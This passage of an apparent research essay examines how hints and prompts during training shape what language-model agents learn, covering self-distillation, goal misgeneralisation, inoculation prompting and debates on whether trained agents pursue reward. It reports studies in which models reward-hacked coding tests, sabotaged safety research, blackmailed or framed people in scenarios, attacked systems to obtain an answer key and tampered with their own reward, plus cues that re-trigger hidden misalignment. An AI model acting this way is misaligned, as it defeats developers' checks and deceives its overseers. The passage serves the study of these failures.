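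Both methods need a model that can make good use of what it reads. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and SDFT did worse than fine-tuning on one with 3 billion. SDPO also became unstable when the copy always used the model's latest weights. SDPO's best accuracy was 36 percent in that case, compared with 49 percent when the copy kept its original weights and about 50 percent when the copy's weights changed slowly.

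Evidence is mixed on whether these methods preserve earlier skills. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT could learn three tasks in turn without losing the earlier ones. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that SDPO speeds up learning on the training task but doesn't prevent forgetting, and can collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

### What the informed copy has no reason to do

Some SDFT models began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. They learned these phrases, along with knowledge, from the copy, which had been given one. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed the phrases by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in the loss, a fix they describe as heuristic.

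This problem is more serious when it affects expressions of doubt. A model that is uncertain of an answer may write "wait" and check its work, but a copy given the solution has little need to. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues consider a gain in efficiency. In one of their examples, GRPO's answer contained "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same reasoning and was wrong, while SDPO's was correct and one-seventh as long.

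Other results suggest that checking can be useful. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that suppressing expressions of uncertainty too much can substantially harm reasoning, even when the model trains on correct answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds similar damage in models that normally search at length for an answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports losses of up to 17 percent of a thinking model's accuracy and argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. A teacher that already has the answer does not show the model how to find it.

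In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested whether worked solutions helped the student at all. They used three sizes of Qwen3, which can answer directly or reason at length first, in what is called thinking mode. Only the teacher used thinking mode, and in some runs it also saw the solution. The first two columns of figures show how often the teacher solved problems that the same model had failed 12 times.

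| Model | Teacher without solution | Teacher with solution | Student's extra accuracy when its teacher had no solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 40.5% | 1.4 points |
| 4B | 1.1% | 64.2% | 15.2 points |
| 8B | 0.0% | 58.6% | 8.6 points |

The solution made the teacher far better at solving problems, but students learned more from a teacher without it. For the smallest model, the difference could be due to chance. Even with the solution, the teacher recognised at most a quarter of the errors in partly finished answers. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the largest gains came from the teacher's thinking mode. Their finding shows that a higher score after self-distillation doesn't prove that the student learned from the privileged information. It doesn't explain SDPO's results, though, because there the copy and the model differ mainly in the feedback.

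### Whether reward still sets the objective

Wrong advice is again the best test. If a developer gave SDFT's copy faulty demonstrations and the copy followed them, training would move the model towards the faults, and no separate reward would oppose this. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, in theory, their loss is equivalent to maximising an implicit reward,

r = ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x),

where c is the demonstration. They describe this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstration, as the model interprets it, is therefore part of the goal. *iSDFT* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the standard method treats the informed copy as the complete solution at each step and not just as an indication of which way to improve.

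SDPO is less clear-cut because a checker still decides which answers are correct, but its result affects training only through what the copy reads. If the reward were right and the error messages were wrong, the model would learn from the error messages. A model that ignored all feedback would have a loss of 0 and could still fail every problem. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's estimates are biased with respect to expected reward. I think the informed copy has replaced reward as the objective in both methods.

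Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. Suppose three possible answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, for an average reward of 0.35, and the teacher with probabilities of 55, 1 and 44 percent, for an average of 0.555. The teacher almost never gives the second answer, so a small step on SDPO's loss mainly takes probability away from that answer, and much of it goes to the worst one. After one such step, the student's probabilities are about 14, 39 and 47 percent, and its average reward falls to 0.33.

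They recommend a loss that averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's, and prove that a small step on it raises the reward whenever the teacher is better than the student. In their experiments it generally did better than SDPO. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the question and the answer, as in mathematics, so it doesn't cover the two-door example, where the reward also depends on something the student can't see. In that example, a student that reads the map earns 0.9 and a teacher that already knows the safe door earns 1, but copying the teacher would reduce the student's average to 0.

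A developer can give reward a direct role again by combining it with the informed copy's signal. Hübotter and colleagues put 90 percent of the weight on GRPO's estimates, and this mixture did much better than SDPO alone on their smallest Qwen3 model but slightly worse on the 8B model. Under a fixed mixture, the copy still shapes the objective, so its weight would have to fall to zero for it to be only a hint. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes another method, RLSD, which uses the copy only to set the size of each update, presumably leaving reward to set the direction. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using SDFT to prepare a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. The copy would then supply only a starting policy.

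## Whether hints change what the agent ends up pursuing

A hint can affect what an agent does after training without changing the reward, even if the hint supplies only a starting policy and the agent then learns from reward alone. Many policies may earn the same reward in every situation that comes up in training and still behave differently elsewhere. Reward can't distinguish between these policies, so the hint can affect which one the agent is more likely to learn.

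This seriously challenges the separation of hints from the objective. When two codes open the same lock, the designer doesn't mind which one the agent uses, but in other tasks the designer may care a great deal which policy the agent learns, and may not find out until the agent is in use.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The game generated new levels automatically, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got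 past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than the reward. The reward function was correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

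*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication with the same result. Another rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the score alone can mislead. The trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels where the coin was placed at random, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, so the trained agent was mostly running into coins on its way past.

A small difference in reward is enough to change what the agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in tests. An agent that runs past half of those coins gives up only 1 percent of the available reward.

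In another of their games, the agent uses keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. An agent can therefore come to treat a means as an end even when the designer rewards only the end.

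These agents had no hints, so the experiments show only that the reward didn't determine which goal they learned. A hint might have changed the result. If the designer had first trained a policy to imitate people playing levels with coins in varied places, and then trained it further on the original levels, the agent might well have kept going for the coin, even though going right would have earned just as much reward on those levels.

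### Useful examples with wrong answers

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how a language model's early habits affect later reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama about 30 percent.

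Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working) more than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same reward. Llama improved substantially when the examples included backtracking, and could match or exceed Qwen.

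Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. With examples that had no reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at about 30 to 35 percent. So the benefit came from the way the examples worked through problems, not from correct answers or longer responses. A faulty record of the ten-choice lock does not help in this way, because it contains only the code.

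More directly relevant to the challenge, which habits the model kept under the same reward depended on the examples it had seen first. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, but the model set subgoals and worked backwards from the target less and less. When the examples showed only backtracking and one of those two declining habits, the model kept that habit.

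This is good evidence that a hint can leave lasting habits, but working backwards is a way of solving puzzles, not a new goal. The evidence also comes from small models and a single game, Countdown. In a further experiment on the same game, Gandhi and colleagues drew the hint from a broader source. They gave Llama extra pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits, and it then did about as well as Qwen. Similar text without the habits helped little.

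### Permission to exploit a flaw

Training can also teach a model much more than the behaviour it rewards. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without disclosing it can start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the wishes of its developers and users.

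Inoculation prompting is an attempt to prevent this. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then removes it after training. Two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method for supervised training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system prompt (text that the developer places before the conversation) describing the model as a malicious assistant. Once that prompt was removed, the models rarely showed the trait they had been inoculated against. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that a prompt which draws out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tends to prevent more of it afterwards. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts without training a model on each one. But many prompts may be weak. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often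 failed to draw out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the untrained model refused.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the researchers trained models on coding tasks with such flaws. The models that learned to exploit them also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the system prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still exploited the flaws but did not become broadly misaligned. This was the most reliable of the preventive measures tested.

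The exploits earned the same reward whether or not the prompt permitted them, but changing the prompt changed what the models did in situations unrelated to coding. This is stronger evidence for the challenge than the coin result, because in this case the researchers varied the information and kept the reward fixed.

One way to understand the effect is to treat each exploit as evidence about what kind of assistant the model is. Suppose there is initially a 99 percent chance that it is obedient, meaning that it follows its developers' wishes. A disobedient assistant exploits a flaw 90 percent of the time, with or without permission. An obedient one does so 80 percent of the time with permission and 1 percent of the time without it. After one exploit without permission, the chance that the assistant is disobedient rises from 1 percent to 48 percent. With permission, it rises only to 1.1 percent.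 Training may similarly strengthen whichever disposition best accounts for the rewarded behaviour, although a neural network doesn't carry out this calculation.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny repeated the main comparison on a smaller scale. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that a model could pass only by exploiting a flaw. By the end of training, the models did this in nearly every attempt. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight from automated conversations and two from scenarios in which the model could gain by blackmailing or framing someone.

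Over five runs, models trained without permission to exploit the tests had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored much lower, about the same as models that had never learned to exploit the tests. Training on a repaired version of the tasks also kept misalignment low.

They then tried to give the permission in advance by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking more favourably, even when an opponent argued against it. But once the model had learned the exploits, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had received neither the documents nor the prompt.

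A different set of documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, did work as intended. Models that then learned to exploit the tests gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad behaviour. This explanation is tentative because they used only one model and one set of tasks. The other documents' failure still shows that a designer can't predict a hint's effect on later learning by asking the model what it believes.

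Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found no benefit from inoculation. They trained publicly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their results as consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment, across four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Average misalignment was highest with the prompt that asked the model to exploit the flaws. However, the low rates of misalignment left little for inoculation to prevent, and the team agreed, in reply to a reader, that these rates and the wide error bars made it hard to conclude much about inoculation.

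*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a narrower effect, on how often models use the exploit itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B trained with a sentence added to their prompts and used a loophole in nearly 100 percent of attempts. When the researchers removed the sentence, both models almost stopped using the loophole.

### Behaviour that returns with a cue

A model that behaves well once the sentence is removed may still have learned the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with a system prompt telling the model it was evil. Prompts that mentioned writing code, including one about writing secure code, also brought some of it back.

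Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that statements similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment, even when they were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but did not disappear when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably had both features, so the results from supervised training may overstate the problem in that setting.

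Diluting the training data has the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With up to 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code, the rate was 22.3 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25 percent for one trained on 90 percent.

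Two later studies examined which cues work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unwanted behaviour in an earlier stage of training. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment, and a negated version of the prompt often did too, although the effect varied widely between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective cues produced internal activity in the model similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicted a cue's strength better than similarity in wording did.

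These results fit the explanation in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) that inoculation ties the behaviour to prompts the model doesn't normally receive. A developer who puts half a solution in the prompt wants the model to keep what it learns once the hint is removed, while a developer who inoculates wants the learned behaviour not to carry over. In both cases the prompt affects how far the learning carries over, but the reward during training doesn't measure this.

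### Whether trained agents pursue reward

How far a hint can influence an agent's aims depends partly on whether training tends to produce agents that pursue reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it generally does not. He counts an agent as pursuing reward if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

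Turner argues that a reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to it. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, the computations behind its action were probably about rubbish and bins, so those are strengthened. Computations about reward are strengthened only if they were already guiding the robot. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't change this, because it also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If the goal is always the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as much.

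Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that they require far more exploration than any real agent could do, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He later added that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

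Christiano replied to Turner's essay, agreeing that trained policies probably aren't pure optimisers of anything. But he expected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to perform better by choosing the actions most likely to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training would usually select for reward-seeking over time. The two approaches would do equally well only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. A possible answer in Turner's essay is that a capable agent that already cares about the task would avoid experiences that might make it care about reward instead.

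A simplified learner shows what turns on this condition. Suppose it chooses between a policy that does the task and a policy that aims at the checker, and that

odds after n updates = starting odds × exp(n · d),

where the odds are those in favour of the policy that aims at the checker, and d is its advantage in average reward. If the checker rejects correct work once in 100 tasks, and only the second policy can get round this, d is 0.01. Starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 against, the second policy becomes equally likely after about 690 updates. A hint that raises the starting odds to a million to one against only delays this to about 1,380 updates. But if the checker is always right, d is 0, and the odds stay wherever the hint put them.

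So, at least for this learner, a hint's influence on the choice between two policies is temporary unless they earn the same reward, in which case it is permanent. An agent that learns from its own attempts might never try a policy that starts with odds of a million to one against it, so the hint's influence could last much longer.

If Christiano is right, reward will eventually override most of an agent's initial habits, provided that training is long enough and reward and task differ often enough. Mistakes in the reward function would then matter a great deal, as would a hint left in it permanently. Turner regards the reward function as a schedule for reinforcing useful computations, not a statement of the goal that the agent will adopt. He cites reward shaping as the most prominent case that doesn't fit the usual view of reward as a statement of what is valuable. A designer who accepts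 Turner's view has less reason to keep hints out of the reward function but more reason to choose them carefully, because they help determine which computations are present when a reward arrives.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a large model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew could be exploited. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised attacks on computer systems to obtain an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to score well. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks.

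This supports Christiano's expectation for training in which exploits often earn more reward than honest work. But the model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task. It had therefore learned to pursue reward in certain situations, which fits Turner's picture better than pursuing reward everywhere would.

### What the defence concedes

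A defender of the separation can reply that it concerns only what training selects for. The reward ranks policies by how they perform in training situations, and a hint outside the reward function doesn't change that ranking. Defenders don't claim that the ranking determines every property of the trained agent.

The reply is correct, but the misbehaviour in Anthropic's study took place outside the training tasks, where the ranking gives no information. A designer therefore can't infer from an unchanged reward that a hint is safe. A permanent penalty for departing from demonstrations can protect against a flawed reward, but it too applies only to situations that come up in training.

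However, moving the hint into the reward function would make matters worse. An altered reward still leaves many policies tied and also changes how the others rank. Suppose 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels have the coin halfway along, where an agent that always goes right will miss it. The designer might also add a progress bonus of up to 30, proportional to how far right the agent gets before the level ends.

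| Training | Average reward, agent that fetches the coin | Average reward, agent that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Coin halfway in 2% of levels | 10 | 9.8 |
| The same, with the progress bonus | 39.7 | 39.8 |

Training on a few varied levels teaches the agent to pursue the coin rather than the competing goal if it gets the plain reward, but teaches it to run past the coin if the reward includes the bonus. More varied training is the main remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it works only if the reward function rewards the right behaviour in the new situations. This is a strong reason to keep hints out of the reward function, even if hints also influence the agent in other ways.

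The experiments on reward hacking also began with a reward for the wrong behavior. Jose and Stastny prevented misalignment either by repairing the tasks, which corrected the reward, or by adding a sentence to the prompt. The sentence left the reward wrong but supplied some of the missing information about what the developers wanted. An inoculation prompt like this one is an unusual hint because the developer chooses it mainly to influence what the model becomes, not to help it find reward.

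The test with wrong advice can't detect this kind of influence, because when policies tie on reward, the advice doesn't conflict with the reward. A designer would have to train agents with and without the hint and compare them in situations that training left out, which requires some idea of which situations to try. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked safe on standard questions until a prompt contained the right cue, and one of the researchers who trained Anthropic's reward-seeking model reports that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of the problem.
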